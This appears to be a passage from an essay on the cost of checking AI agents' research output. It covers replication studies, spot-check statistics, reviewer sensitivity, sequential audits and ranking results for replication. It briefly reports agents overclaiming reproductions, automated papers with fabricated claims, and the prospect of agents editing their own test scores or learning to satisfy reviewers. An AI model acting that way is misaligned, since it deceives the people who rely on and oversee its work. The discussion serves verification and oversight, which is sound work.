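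At these rates, one hour of a person's time costs as much as 37 hours of an agent's. In the August study, five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, so model use cost at most $960 per behaviour, which would pay a person for about six and a half hours. Paying someone to examine the winning method for one working day would cost more than the agents did.

In the April study, by contrast, the agents' work cost $18,000, slightly more than the $16,800 that two researchers would cost for seven eight-hour days at $150 an hour each. But the agents got a far better score than the researchers did.

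At the same rate, reviewing the agent swarms' output at Purdue would cost roughly $190,000, assuming three eight-hour days for each of the 53 items, or 1,272 hours in total. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that the agents' work in the first four weeks would have cost somewhat over $15,000 if they had paid by the amount of text instead of by subscription. The review would therefore cost about 12 times as much as the agents' work.

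This is only an illustration, and some of its inputs could easily be wrong. At one day per item instead of three, the ratio falls to about four. The $150 is what one project paid alignment researchers, and an optimisation expert might charge more or less. The $15,000 also includes a lot of checking. Gusev and Bernal Neira had five fresh agents review every stage of each paper, and they think that turning results into papers used more text than obtaining the results did. The pay-by-use figure is better to divide by than the $800 a month the two actually paid for their subscriptions, because a subscription price is a poor guide to what the computing cost the AI companies. Dividing by the $800 would make the ratio well over 200.

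The ratio is much lower when the experiment is expensive. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that ScientistTwo, the Google system that improves on published machine learning methods, costs about $3,800 per problem. The same three days of expert review as in the Purdue example would cost $3,600, so the ratio is about one.

For a fixed level of capability, though, production keeps getting cheaper. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite measurements showing that the price fell about five- to tenfold a year. If next year's agents could produce the Purdue material for a fifth of the price and people took just as long to review it, the ratio of review cost to production cost would rise from about 12 to over 60. In practice, people tend to spend some of that saving on more capable models, whose prices have been rising.

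### What replication costs when agents do it

Agents can also do the checking. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful cost figure in *RECLAIM*, which tested whether agents could reproduce 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. For each paper, they picked the cheapest reported experiment that still supported the main claim, and decided in advance how close the agent's result had to be to the published one. Each of four AI models then attempted every paper once.

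An agent's attempt to reproduce a paper cost $12.21 on average, 78% of it for processor time. At $150 an hour, the same money would pay for about five minutes of a person's work. But most attempts failed. The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers whose authors had released code, data and trained models. The best rate was 27% for papers missing the trained model and 15% for papers missing the code.

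Dividing the total bill by the 73 successes gives $66 per confirmed reproduction. In general, if an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average cost of a success is *c*/*p*. Someone who wants a particular paper reproduced can't count on paying $66, because the successes came mostly from the easier papers, and paying for another attempt may not help with a paper that all four agents failed to reproduce.

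The $66 also doesn't include the work of checking which attempts succeeded. The agents claimed 128 reproductions, and one claimed 43 when only 10 of its attempts had worked. Salunkhe and colleagues used another AI model to read the logs and recalculate the scores from saved outputs. Three people then graded all the attempts to test that model's reliability. Its verdicts matched theirs fairly well, with an F1 score (a measure that penalizes both missed and false confirmations) of 0.82 out of 1.

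Attempts that fail for no clear reason have an even bigger hidden cost. In 76 of the 400 cases, the agent followed the method faithfully but got a number too far from the published one. The agent may have made a small mistake, the random seed or the hardware may have affected the result, or the paper may be wrong. Salunkhe and colleagues could not tell which, because no person had reproduced the papers on the same machines. To find out, a person has to investigate, and one working day of that costs $1,200, almost a hundred times as much as the attempt.

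Salunkhe and colleagues left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models to save money. The best current agents would probably succeed more often than these rates suggest, but would presumably cost more per attempt.

Success also depends heavily on the task. In the CORE-Bench benchmark, agents rerun released code, but only from papers whose code is known to work. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, no agent scored above 21% on its hardest tasks in 2024, but a late-2025 model reached 78%, and the maintainers now consider the benchmark solved. Agents can now do most reruns of this kind, but a lot of released code outside the benchmark doesn't work.

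PaperBench is much harder, because agents have to write all the code themselves. In early 2025, the best agent scored 27% on a subset of papers that human researchers also attempted, and the humans scored 41%. PaperBench gives partial credit for individual steps, so these scores aren't the percentage of papers replicated. Gusev and Bernal Neira looked for newer results in September 2026 and found none, so the results are weak evidence of what agents can do today.

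Other evidence suggests that agents have improved a lot at replicating papers. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) describes 12 attempts to replicate four papers using OpenAI's GPT-5.4, without the original code. The agent matched every target result in all 12 attempts, and took an average of 1.9 to 6.9 hours depending on the paper. Many people have reimplemented some of the methods, so the model had probably seen similar code in training. The agent might take much longer on a method that nobody else has tried.

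Replication may also get cheaper if smaller models can learn to do it. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Hughes, 2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks it had not seen in training. However, the model uses other coding agents as tools, so its small size doesn't show the total cost of a replication.

*MLReplicate* reports even lower costs, but for generating new papers rather than replicating existing ones. Its researchers turned eight award-winning papers into short specifications, and six automated systems wrote new papers from them. Each new paper typically cost between $0.46 and $17.72 and took between four minutes and eight hours. The cheapest system ran no experiments, and nobody checked whether the other systems' experiments held up. Even among the ten papers that passed the automated screening, 59%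 of the human experts' reviews reported fabricated or unsupported claims.

Those papers are an extreme case of a check costing more than the original work. With Agent Laboratory, one of the systems, each paper cost $0.92. Even if each review took only an hour, three expert reviews of one paper would cost $450 at the August study's rate, almost 500 times as much as writing it.

### Replication outside machine learning

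*Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (Huang, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 reproduce calculations from 111 published papers in computational physics. The agent had a loose limit of two to four hours per paper on an ordinary workstation. It came within 5% of the published value for 75.8% of 571 claims. The agent chose which claims it could attempt in the time, so this isn't the success rate for everything in the papers.

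The agent also raised serious concerns about the methods in about 42% of the papers, without being asked. Of these 88 concerns, 85 came up only after it ran a calculation. The papers had already passed peer review, which presumably removed many of the errors that a reader could spot. Still, the finding is a good reason to do reruns even when reading takes fewer resources.

One paper took far more work because it relied on an old simulation program that failed without warning. Huang and the agent needed roughly a week to get the whole calculation working. If that week took 40 hours of Huang's time, the labor would cost $6,000 at $150 an hour. Once the program worked, another agent examined the paper's claims in two hours and 11 minutes and found problems that the journal's referees had missed. A team that checks many results from the same program needs to make a repair like this only once.

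Someone still had to check the agents' own work. A referee reviewing Huang's manuscript noticed that an agent had drawn the wrong conclusion from one of its calculations of atomic vibrations.

### When many people replicate at once

With agents, a large community can try to reproduce most of a conference's papers. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event in 2026 in which 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers. Hugging Face, which organised the event, gave 750 of them free processor time. The participants produced 6,816 records of their attempts, about three per paper, and an AI judge reviewed them.

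The judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers, but only 266 papers (12%) reproduced fully. For 242 papers, different teams reached conflicting results, so a second replication can create more work instead of settling the matter. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, the organisers also rechecked every reported refutation, because wrongly announcing that a paper is false harms its authors.

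### What saved files do to the cost

A team can make later checks much easier by saving the right files, most importantly the code, while the agents are running. The strongest agent in Salunkhe and colleagues' tests reproduced 41% of papers that came with code, data and trained models, but only 12% of those without code. Most successful attempts just ran the authors' main script. The papers without code may also have been harder to reproduce for other reasons, so the missing code might not explain the whole gap.

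People have done better than 12% without code. *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, published in The Gradient, describes one researcher's attempts to reimplement 255 machine learning papers, of which 162 (64%) succeeded. The two sets of papers are very different, so this doesn't show that people are five times better. The researcher was also an expert making a sustained effort, while the agents had one attempt each and usually stopped long before they ran out of processor time.

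Releasing the code is often not enough to make a result reproducible. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) cites an attempt to reproduce eight language processing papers with open code and data, in which only a quarter of the papers could be reproduced. Salunkhe and colleagues found seven papers where the released settings differed from those in the paper. Some agents also lost time because the software they needed had no version for their processors. Saving the exact settings and a copy of the whole software environment prevents both problems.

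A checkpoint is a saved copy of the trained model. With it, a reviewer can test the model on fresh problems in minutes, instead of spending hours or weeks training it again. The test can expose an inflated score, but checking whether the training method would work a second time requires training the model again, preferably with several new seeds.

Saved seeds mostly help with an exact rerun, which only confirms the reported numbers. They also let a reviewer rule out luck as the cause when a rerun gives a different answer. Logs are more useful because they record which runs the agent discarded and let a reviewer recalculate a score from the saved outputs without any training.

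Agents with access to an experiment's code and logs can also audit it before anyone reruns it. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI system check 100 randomly chosen papers against their code. It could not retrieve code for 13 of them. In the other 87, it reported 609 discrepancies, each with references to specific places in the paper and the code so that a person could look them up quickly. Eleven researchers examined 120 of these discrepancies and judged 1.7% to be wrong, or 10% to be either wrong or trivial. That is a low rate of false alarms, but it doesn't show how many errors the system missed.

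For just 8% of the papers, the system could find code that produced every result it traced. People who write up months of work often can't recover all their scripts. This is easier to avoid with agents, because the software that runs them can record every command and file automatically, and storing those records costs very little compared with training.

A replicator who reads the original experiment's saved code may copy its mistakes. A team that wants an independent replication therefore has to withhold the code, and the replicator has to redo most of the work the code would have saved.

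## How many results to spot-check

When fully checking a result takes more work than the experiment did, most teams will check some of their results and use those to judge the rest. This works only if they choose the results at random. Suppose agents have delivered 20 results a day for 80 working days. A reviewer who manages three checks a day picks 60 of the 1,600 results at random, spends 20 working days on them, and finds nothing wrong. Even so, up to about 5% of the results, or about 80, could still be wrong.

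### What 60 clean checks rule out

If a share *p* of the results is wrong, a randomly chosen result is right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all right with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The chance of finding at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

| Error rate | Wrong results among 1,600 | Chance that 60 checks find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8 | 26% |
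| 1% | 16 | 45% |
| 2% | 32 | 70% |
| 5% | 80 | 95% |
| 10% | 160 | 99.8% |

So 60 checks would almost certainly expose an error rate of 10%, but would miss an error rate of 1% more often than not.

The highest error rate *p* that is still compatible with a clean sample of *n* results is the solution to (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications.

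For 60 checks, the rule gives 5%. The true limit is slightly lower because a reviewer never draws the same result twice. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026), which is about estimating how many relevant items a search missed, gives the exact calculation for a batch of known size. In the example, this calculation lowers the limit from 80 wrong results to 76. The difference matters more in small batches. If someone checked ten of the 53 items that the agents at Purdue produced and found them all sound, 12 of the 53 could still be wrong.

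These limits have 95% confidence, which means that if 5% of the results were wrong, a clean sample of 60 would come up less than one time in 20. There may well be far fewer than 80 wrong results, or none. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper limit as a cautious estimate can lead to poor decisions later. To decide whether to spend another 3,080 hours checking the other 1,540 results, the team needs to know how many errors it can expect to find. Someone who considered every error rate equally likely before the checks would now expect about 25. Another standard starting assumption gives about 13. The assumption matters this much because a clean sample contains so little information, so the team should also use what it knows from earlier batches.

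Each error found in the spot-check raises the upper limit on the overall error rate. If one of 60 checked results is wrong, the overall rate could be as high as 7.7%, or about 123 wrong results. If two are wrong, it could be as high as 10.1%, or about 162.

If a reviewer finds no errors in a sample, it might also be worth checking the reviewer's work. Most of the runs that Fei and colleagues examined ended in unsupported conclusions, so a reviewer who finds nothing wrong with 60 results from similar agents and tasks may be missing errors.

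### When reviewers miss errors

The formula above assumes that a reviewer who checks a wrong result always notices. In practice, they notice with some probability *s*, the sensitivity of the check. A random check then finds an error with probability *p·s*, so the chance that *n* checks find at least one falls to

1 − (1 − *p·s*)<sup>*n*</sup>

and the rule of three becomes *p* ≈ 3/(*n·s*). If the reviewer notices one error in three, the 60 clean checks allow an error rate of about 15%, or 240 wrong results. Getting back to 5% would take 180 clean checks, which is 60 working days instead of 20.

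When medical journals tested their own reviewers, the reviewers caught roughly one in three errors. Godlee et al. (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer-Review of Blinding Reviewers*, put eight errors into a paper that the BMJ was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied found two of the eight on average. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a difference. In another trial that year, William Baxt and colleagues sent a made-up manuscript to reviewers for an emergency medicine journal, who found about a third of its major errors.

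Training doesn't seem to help reviewers find many more errors. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 607 BMJ reviewers to one of two kinds of training or to none, and sent every reviewer three papers, each with nine major errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper and 3.0 in the third, with only small differences between the groups.

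These reviewers only read the papers. Someone who audits the code or reruns the experiment should find more errors. The trials may also understate what reviewers noticed, since a reviewer who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list the others. On the other hand, 84% of the BMJ reviewers in the 1998 trial found at least one error in a paper that had eight, and a reviewer is less likely to notice that something is wrong in an agent's result with a single bug. A sensitivity of one third is therefore a reasonable guess for reading reports, but probably too low for code audits or reruns.

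A team can measure the sensitivity of its own reviewers in the same way. It takes some results it knows are sound and plants an error in each, such as the misplaced line that doubles the training steps. It reruns the code so that the reported numbers match, and mixes these results into the review queue without telling the reviewers which they are. The share of planted errors that the reviewers find estimates *s*. The share of unchanged sound results in the same queue that they wrongly flag gives the false alarm rate. The team must keep a list of the planted results so that nobody uses one by mistake.

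This estimate is uncertain too. If the reviewer catches ten of 30 planted errors, their sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%. The same 60 clean checks would then be consistent with an error rate as high as about 9% if sensitivity is 53%, or 29% if it is 17%. The 30 extra checks would take the reviewer ten working days, half as long as the sample. That's a lot of time to spend on results nobody needs, but without these checks, the 5% figure could easily be too low by a factor of three.

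If real errors are common enough, two reviewers can instead check the same results separately. Suppose the first finds five wrong results and the second finds two of those five. The second reviewer's estimated sensitivity is about 40%, though five is a very small sample. This method usually overestimates sensitivity because reviewers tend to notice the same obvious errors and miss the same subtle ones.

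False alarms cause a different problem, because someone has to check every flagged result. Luo and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 78% and a false alarm rate of 30%. At those rates, a model checking 60 results from a batch with a 5% error rate would flag about 19, but only about two of those would be wrong.

### Why no single percentage is right

A rule such as "check one result in ten" leads to too few checks in some batches and far too many in others, though it is easy to follow and to write into a policy.

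Suppose a team wants to estimate an error rate of around 5% to within three percentage points. In a very large batch, the number of checks it needs is about

*n* = 1.96² · *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *d* is the margin of 0.03 and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. This comes to 203. The size of the batch doesn't appear in the formula, and only matters when the sample is a large part of the batch. The middle column of the table includes a correction for this.

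| Results in the batch | Checks to estimate the error rate | Checks for a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 135 (34%) | 103 (26%) |
| 1,600 | 180 (11%) | 414 (26%) |
| 16,000 | 200 (1.3%) | About 4,140 (26%) |
| 160,000 | 203 (0.1%) | About 41,400 (26%) |

A team that checks 10% of results would check only 40 in the smallest batch. In the largest it would check 16,000, almost 80 times as many as it needs to estimate the error rate.

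The last column is for a team that cannot tolerate even a few bad results. If the team checks a share *q* of the batch, it misses any particular bad result with probability 1 − *q*, and misses all ten with probability about (1 − *q*)<sup>10</sup>. To reduce the chance of missing all ten to 5%, *q* has to be about 26%, however large the batch is. If there is only one bad result, the team has to check 95% of the batch, or 1,520 of the 1,600, for a 95% chance of finding it.

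Catching one of ten bad results also leaves the other nine in the batch. To have a 95% chance of catching all ten, the team would have to check 1,592 of the 1,600 results. Spot checks are a good way to estimate how many results are wrong, but they leave most of the errors in place. If 80 of the 1,600 were wrong, a reviewer who misses nothing would find three of them on average in 60 checks, leaving 77.

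The 26% applies only if the number of bad results stays at ten as the batch grows. If the error rate stays the same instead, a batch of 16,000 has 100 bad results, and checking about 470 (3%) gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. A constant error rate is the more natural assumption for ordinary mistakes. A fixed number makes more sense for rare events, such as an agent finding a way to edit its own test scores a few times.

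How many bad results a team can tolerate depends on how it will use the batch. If it averages over 1,600 experiments to learn which kinds of training order tend to help, a few dozen wrong ones may hardly change the answer. But knowing that 95% of the batch is right isn't much use when a single result could decide whether a company releases a model. In that case the team will want to check the most important results instead of a random selection, but those results can't serve as a random sample of the rest.

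### Deciding after each check

In sequential sampling, the reviewer decides after each check whether to accept the batch, reject it or continue. This saves time over a fixed sample when the answer is obvious early on. If seven of the first ten results are wrong, the reviewer can reject the batch without checking another 50.

Abraham Wald worked out a rule for this in the 1940s. Suppose the team wants to accept a batch if 2% of it is wrong and reject it if 8% is wrong, with about a 5% risk of getting either case wrong. Under Wald's rule, it accepts the batch after 47 clean checks. Each error it finds adds 23 checks to that number. It rejects the batch if three of the first 22 results are wrong, or four of the first 45, and so on. On average, this takes about 80 checks if 2% of the results are wrong and about 60 if 8% are. A fixed sample with the same risks takes 129 checks every time.

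In *Sequential Audit Sampling with Statistical Guarantees*, Kato and Nakagawa (2026) develop a rule of this kind for financial audits, in which auditors check a sample of a company's records. The auditor sets a tolerable error rate, a margin around it within which either decision is acceptable, and the maximum risk of a wrong decision. A computer simulates thousands of audits at the two edges of that margin, where the decision is hardest, and uses them to calculate upper and lower limits on the share of errors at each stage of the audit. After each item, the auditor compares the share of errors so far with these limits and stops if it is outside them. If that never happens, the auditor checks every record and knows the true error rate.

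They tested the rule on three public data sets, replaying each one 1,000 times in random order. The data sets aren't records of real audits, but the true error rates are known, so the wrong decisions can be counted.

| Items | True error rate | Tolerable error rate | Average number of checks | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 776 | 39.3% | 30% | 34 | 2.2% |
| 5,627 | 0.07% | 1% | 429 | 0% |
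| 6,752 | 1.27% | 1% | 913 | 4.6% |

The third data set took the most checks because its error rate was so close to the tolerable rate. The second took over 400 even though only four of its 5,627 items were wrong. The rule of three explains the high count, since showing that an error rate is below 1.2%, the upper edge of the margin, takes about 250 checks even when no errors turn up.

The length of a sequential audit is hard to predict. For the third data set, the middle 80% of replays took between 179 and 1,889 checks. At three checks a day, that is about 60 to 630 working days, which makes it hard to schedule reviewers. A team can set a maximum, but then some audits will end without an answer. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), which tests whether AI models treat groups of people alike, found that in one easy case its sequential method used an average of 191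 queries from a budget of 4,000 and was right every time. In a case near the threshold, the method used about 2,750 queries and was right only 20% of the time, counting runs without a verdict as wrong.

The team has to set its stopping rule before the first check. Suppose 5% of the results are wrong and the team keeps drawing new samples of 60 until one comes out clean. A single sample has less than a 5% chance of being clean, but the chance that at least one of five is clean is 21%, so reporting only the clean one doesn't show that the error rate is below 5%. Kato and Nakagawa note that the audit manual for United States government agencies similarly tells auditors to plan any extension of a sample in advance.

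Sequential rules have a long history outside accounting. Lai studied them in *Sequential Tests for Hypergeometric Distributions* for election forecasts and for inspecting batches of goods, where the inspector also draws from a limited number of items. These rules don't make up for a poor reviewer, though. If the reviewer notices only a third of the errors, a batch with 6% wrong looks like one with 2% wrong, and Wald's rule will usually accept it.

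### Tracing errors back to their source

A failed check can reveal other wrong results from the same source. Volunteer computing has long used this idea. In SETI@home, hundreds of thousands of people lent their computers to search radio telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence, with each computer doing small pieces of the work. Any of these people could have deliberately sent back false answers, and the organisers of such a project can't redo all the work.

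Sarmenta, in *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*, proposes checking a random share *q* of each computer's answers. If a computer fails one check, the organisers throw away everything it has sent, have other computers redo the work, and ban it. When a share *f* of the computers is dishonest and each does *n* jobs, the share of accepted answers that are still wrong is at most about

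(*f* / (1 − *f*)) · 1 / (*q·n·e*)

where *e* is about 2.72. With 20% dishonest computers, 10% of answers checked and 50 jobs each, this comes to 1.8%. With 500 jobs each it is 0.18%, because a dishonest computer has to survive ten times as many checks.

The formula gives the worst case, in which dishonest computers cheat at the rate that does the most damage. If the organisers check 10% of results, a computer that cheats on every job has only a 0.5% chance of getting through 50 jobs undetected. One that cheats on about a fifth of them has a 37% chance, and its false answers then stay in the results. One that cheats even less often is harder to catch but does less harm. At this rate of checking, a dishonest computer gets fewer than four false answers accepted on average, however many jobs it does.

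Spot-checking adds only about 11% more computing. The usual alternative is voting, which at least doubles the work because several computers do every job and the organisers accept the answer that enough of them agree on. Sarmenta calculates that if 20% of the computers are dishonest, getting down to one error in a million would take more than 32 times the original work with voting alone, but about three times with voting and spot checks combined.

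The analogy to research agents is weaker than it looks. Sarmenta assumes that most computers are honest and that the dishonest ones can be banned. Copies of the same AI model share similar weaknesses, so *f* may be close to 0 for some kinds of error and close to 1 for others. As *f* approaches 1, the formula no longer gives a useful limit. Voting doesn't catch these shared errors either, because copies that make the same mistake will agree with each other. Replacing a banned agent with another copy of the same model doesn't change much.

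Agents that aren't saboteurs also make occasional mistakes. Suppose 32 agents each produced 50 of the 1,600 results, with an error rate of 5%. If a reviewer checks five results from each agent, about 23% of the agents will fail at least one check. Throwing away all of those agents' work would discard hundreds of sound results from agents no worse than the others.

When a spot check finds a wrong result, the team can look for other results with the same cause. For example, if a line of code doubled the training steps, the team can search the saved code for every experiment that used the same script and withdraw all of their results. A single two-hour check might then remove 40 wrong results. This is much more effective than continuing to sample, but someone has to work out why the first result was wrong.

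### Shared code, new models and errors nobody recognises

Shared code can also make a sample much weaker than it looks. Suppose the 1,600 results come from 40 projects with 40 results each, and every project has its own training script. Two of the scripts contain the bug, so 80 results are wrong. A reviewer who draws 60 results at random from the whole batch has a 96% chance of picking at least one of the 80.

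But once reviewers have understood one script, they can quickly check more results from the same project, so they might pick six projects at random and check ten results in each. This also makes 60 checks, but the chance of picking at least one of the two bad projects is only 28%. The ten results from a project succeed or fail together, so the sample is worth about as much as six checks.

A random draw from the whole batch doesn't have this problem, even if errors are heavily clustered. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026), a paper on skipping some of the safety calculations for power grids, proves a guarantee of this kind for a fixed set of cases with any pattern of errors. The checks must be drawn at random and independently of where the errors are. The guarantee covers only that set of cases, so shared code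 matters again when the team wants to predict the error rate of new projects. A random draw of 60 results would include about 31 of the 40 scripts, and checking several results from one script reveals little more about new scripts than checking one. The limit for future projects is therefore closer to 9% than 5%.

The error rate can also change while the checks are under way. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) gives a limit that holds even if the risk of an error changes over time and depends on earlier errors. If all the checks are clean, it equals the limit from (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. But it applies to the average risk over the checked cases, and the risk in later cases may be quite different.

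A new model is the most obvious reason for such a change. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date. The same is true of an error rate. A newer model might make fewer mistakes, or just as many if its users give it harder problems. Reviewers' sensitivity can also change, because once a model stops making obvious mistakes, only subtle ones are left to find. A team that changes models should therefore draw a new sample and plant new errors. If 60 checks take 20 working days, a team that changes its model every month will finish measuring each model just as it is replaced.

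Checking a few of the latest results every day would at least show a sudden jump in the error rate. At one check a day, an error rate that rises to 20% will usually show up within a week, while a rise from 2% to 4% could go unnoticed for months.

Errors that reviewers can't recognise are worse, because no amount of sampling reveals them. Suppose 5% of the results are wrong because of a leak in the test data that nobody has thought to look for. The reviewer could check all 1,600 results, find nothing, and report an error rate of zero. Planted errors don't solve this, since people can only plant the kinds of error they already know about. A second reviewer with the same training will probably miss the leak too. The problem is most serious for tasks that are hard to supervise, where people make systematic errors of judgement. Training agents to satisfy reviewers could also make the errors that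 reviewers miss more common.

Independent replication on new data has a better chance of finding problems that the ordinary checks miss. If the team replicates ten of the 60 results this way and three fail, it learns that something is wrong. Ten successful replications would be weaker evidence, because about a quarter of the results could still be wrong.

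## Choosing which results get a full replication

Random checks show how often agents' results are wrong, but they take as much effort for a result nobody will use as for one that decides whether a company releases a model. A team that can do only a few full replications needs some way to choose which results to replicate.

### When a replication is worth its cost

Suppose a result is wrong with probability *p*, and relying on it would then lose *L*. A replication catches the error with probability *s*, its sensitivity, so on average it prevents a loss of *p·L·s*. It is worth doing when this is more than its cost *c*:

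*p·L·s* > *c*

The loss and the cost have to be in the same unit, such as hours of work. If the team can't run every replication that passes this test, it can rank the results by *p·L·s*/*c*, the loss prevented per hour of replication work, and work down the list. The table assumes a sensitivity of 80% for all three results.

| Result | Chance it is wrong | Loss if wrong | Cost of replication | Loss prevented on average | Loss prevented per hour spent |
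|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 1,000 hours | 10 hours | 40 hours | 4 |
| B | 30% | 50 hours | 1 hour | 12 hours | 12 |
| C | 50% | 5 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours | 1 |

B comes first, then A, then C, although C is the likeliest to be wrong. Replicating C only breaks even.

The ranking can lead to a poor choice when one replication would use most of the budget. A team with ten hours that starts with B has nine left, which isn't enough for A. Replicating B and C prevents a loss of 14 hours, while replicating A alone would have prevented a loss of 40. The rule also doesn't account for false alarms. If replications sometimes fail for sound results, the team should add the expected loss from discarding good work to *c*.

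The rule assumes that the team would otherwise use the result, but the team can drop a result that is very likely wrong. If a sound result would gain the team *G*, even a perfect replication is worth only the smaller of *p·L* and (1 − *p*)·*G*. Suppose C would save three hours when right. On average, using it unchecked would gain 1.5 hours and lose 2.5, so the team should drop it. A perfect replication would be worth 1.5 hours, less than the two it would take.

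### Replication value and its critics

Psychologists have far more published studies than they can replicate, and some have tried to develop a systematic way to choose among them. *Deciding What to Replicate* (Isager, van Aert and colleagues, 2021) defines a claim's replication value as the value of knowing whether it is true, multiplied by how uncertain people are about it. Uncertainty is highest when the claim is equally likely to be true or false, so a claim that is 95% likely to be false scores as low as one that is 95% likely to be true. This suits a team that would drop a result it doesn't believe.

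They also consider the cost of a replication and how much uncertainty it would remove. Repeating a badly designed study removes little uncertainty, however important the claim.

Isager, van 't Veer and Lakens (2025), in *Replication value as a function of citation impact and sample size*, turn this into a formula that needs only public information:

replication value = (citations / (age in years + 1)) · 1/√(sample size)

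One formula for choosing which studies to replicate gives a score of 1 to a three-year-old paper with 40 citations and 100 participants. When researchers applied the formula to psychology, 167 replicated studies had a median score of 1.01, compared with 0.22 for 4,071 other studies. They call this preliminary evidence, partly because the formula could agree with people's choices of what to replicate and both could be wrong. They also counted the citations years after people had made those choices.

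Researchers may not be choosing which studies to replicate by importance. Kamermans, Dudda and colleagues (2026), in *The is-ought problem in deciding what to replicate*, looked at the reasons given in 1,075 psychology replications. Only 5% mentioned the influence of the original study, while in 46% the researchers were repeating their own work. These counts are also preliminary. Kamermans and colleagues add that sample size does not capture other reasons for doubt, such as conflicting results or a flawed method.

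Feldman (2025), in *The value of replications goes beyond replicability*, argues that citations and sample size are too crude to measure what a replication is worth, because replicators also find errors in the original paper, improve its measurements and learn whether the effect holds in other places. Feldman, whose team has completed over 120 replications, reports that journal reviewers have already used replication value to judge finished replications, although it was meant to help people choose new ones. That is a good objection to using the formula as a bar for publication, but a weaker one to using it to rank candidates when a team can't replicate them all.

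A team with 1,600 new results from agents can't use this formula directly, because nobody has cited those results yet. It needs other ways to estimate the probability of error and the loss.

### How likely is this result to be wrong?

Surprising results deserve more suspicion. Suppose an agent's experiments give positive results for 80% of ideas that work and 5% of those that don't. If half of the agent's ideas work, about 6% of its positive results are wrong. If only one idea in 20 works, about 54% are wrong, even though the experiments are just as good.

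The size of the effect and the number of seeds behind it also matter. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of two points, a method that is no better than the original will still beat it by three points or more about 14% of the time when each is tested on one seed, and about 1% of the time with five seeds each. These calculations only cover luck, not bugs or leaks.

People can also predict with some accuracy which results will replicate. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* describes two teams that forecast which claims from 3,000 papers would replicate. One team ran prediction markets, where people trade bets and the price serves as the forecast, and the other had small groups discuss each claim. When checked against 37 replications, the markets were right 73% of the time and the groups 68%. *How Replicable Are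 Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) reports that prediction markets are too optimistic, and recommends a cheaper method that calculates the chance of replication from the original study's statistics.

Automated forecasts of whether a result will replicate have a mixed record. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems tested could not distinguish claims that replicate from claims that don't. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* describes a public contest between newer systems. No team in the first round did better than answering "50%" every time, but eight of 15 did in the third. In that third round, which had only 41 claims, those in the top fifth of the ratings replicated 61% of the time and those in the bottom fifth 29%.

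A team replicating only the bottom fifth would find a failure 71% of the time, compared with 54% if it chose at random, which is a useful but modest gain. In the example with A, B and C, the losses differ by a factor of 200 and the costs by a factor of ten. A rough estimate of the loss may therefore improve the ranking more than a better forecast would.

All of those claims came from social and health research. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had five leading AI models predict how 288 proposed changes would affect a program's score. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the outcomes. Its predictions were very good for a task about toxic comments and much worse for one about identifying dog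 breeds.

Bansal and colleagues also report that every model underestimated large changes. When the score rose by two units, the best model had predicted a rise of about 1.2 on average. Any imperfect forecaster tends to do this, because it can't account for everything that makes a change unusually large. The same figures imply that when the model predicted a rise of one unit, the actual rise averaged about 0.8. So if a team replicates every result that exceeds its forecast, it will select many real improvements along with the errors.

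Human experts aren't obviously better at this. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), groups of five experts picked the better of two ideas in language processing 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance. A trained AI system got 77% on the full test set, which was easier, and 63.6% on a separate set of 35 unpublished ideas.

Experts may be able to tell which experimental outcomes they can predict. In *SciPredict* (2026), which covers the natural sciences, experts predicted only about 20% of outcomes correctly overall, but they got 80% right on questions they had judged predictable and 5% on those they had judged unpredictable. A result that contradicts an expert's confident prediction is therefore a better candidate for replication than one that contradicts a guess.

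### What would a wrong result cost?

The loss depends on what people will do with the result. If nobody will act differently whether it is right or wrong, *L* is zero and there is no reason to replicate it. If a company will use it to decide whether to release a model, *L* could be far larger than the cost of any replication. Most results are in between, and the loss is mainly the time people and agents waste building on them.

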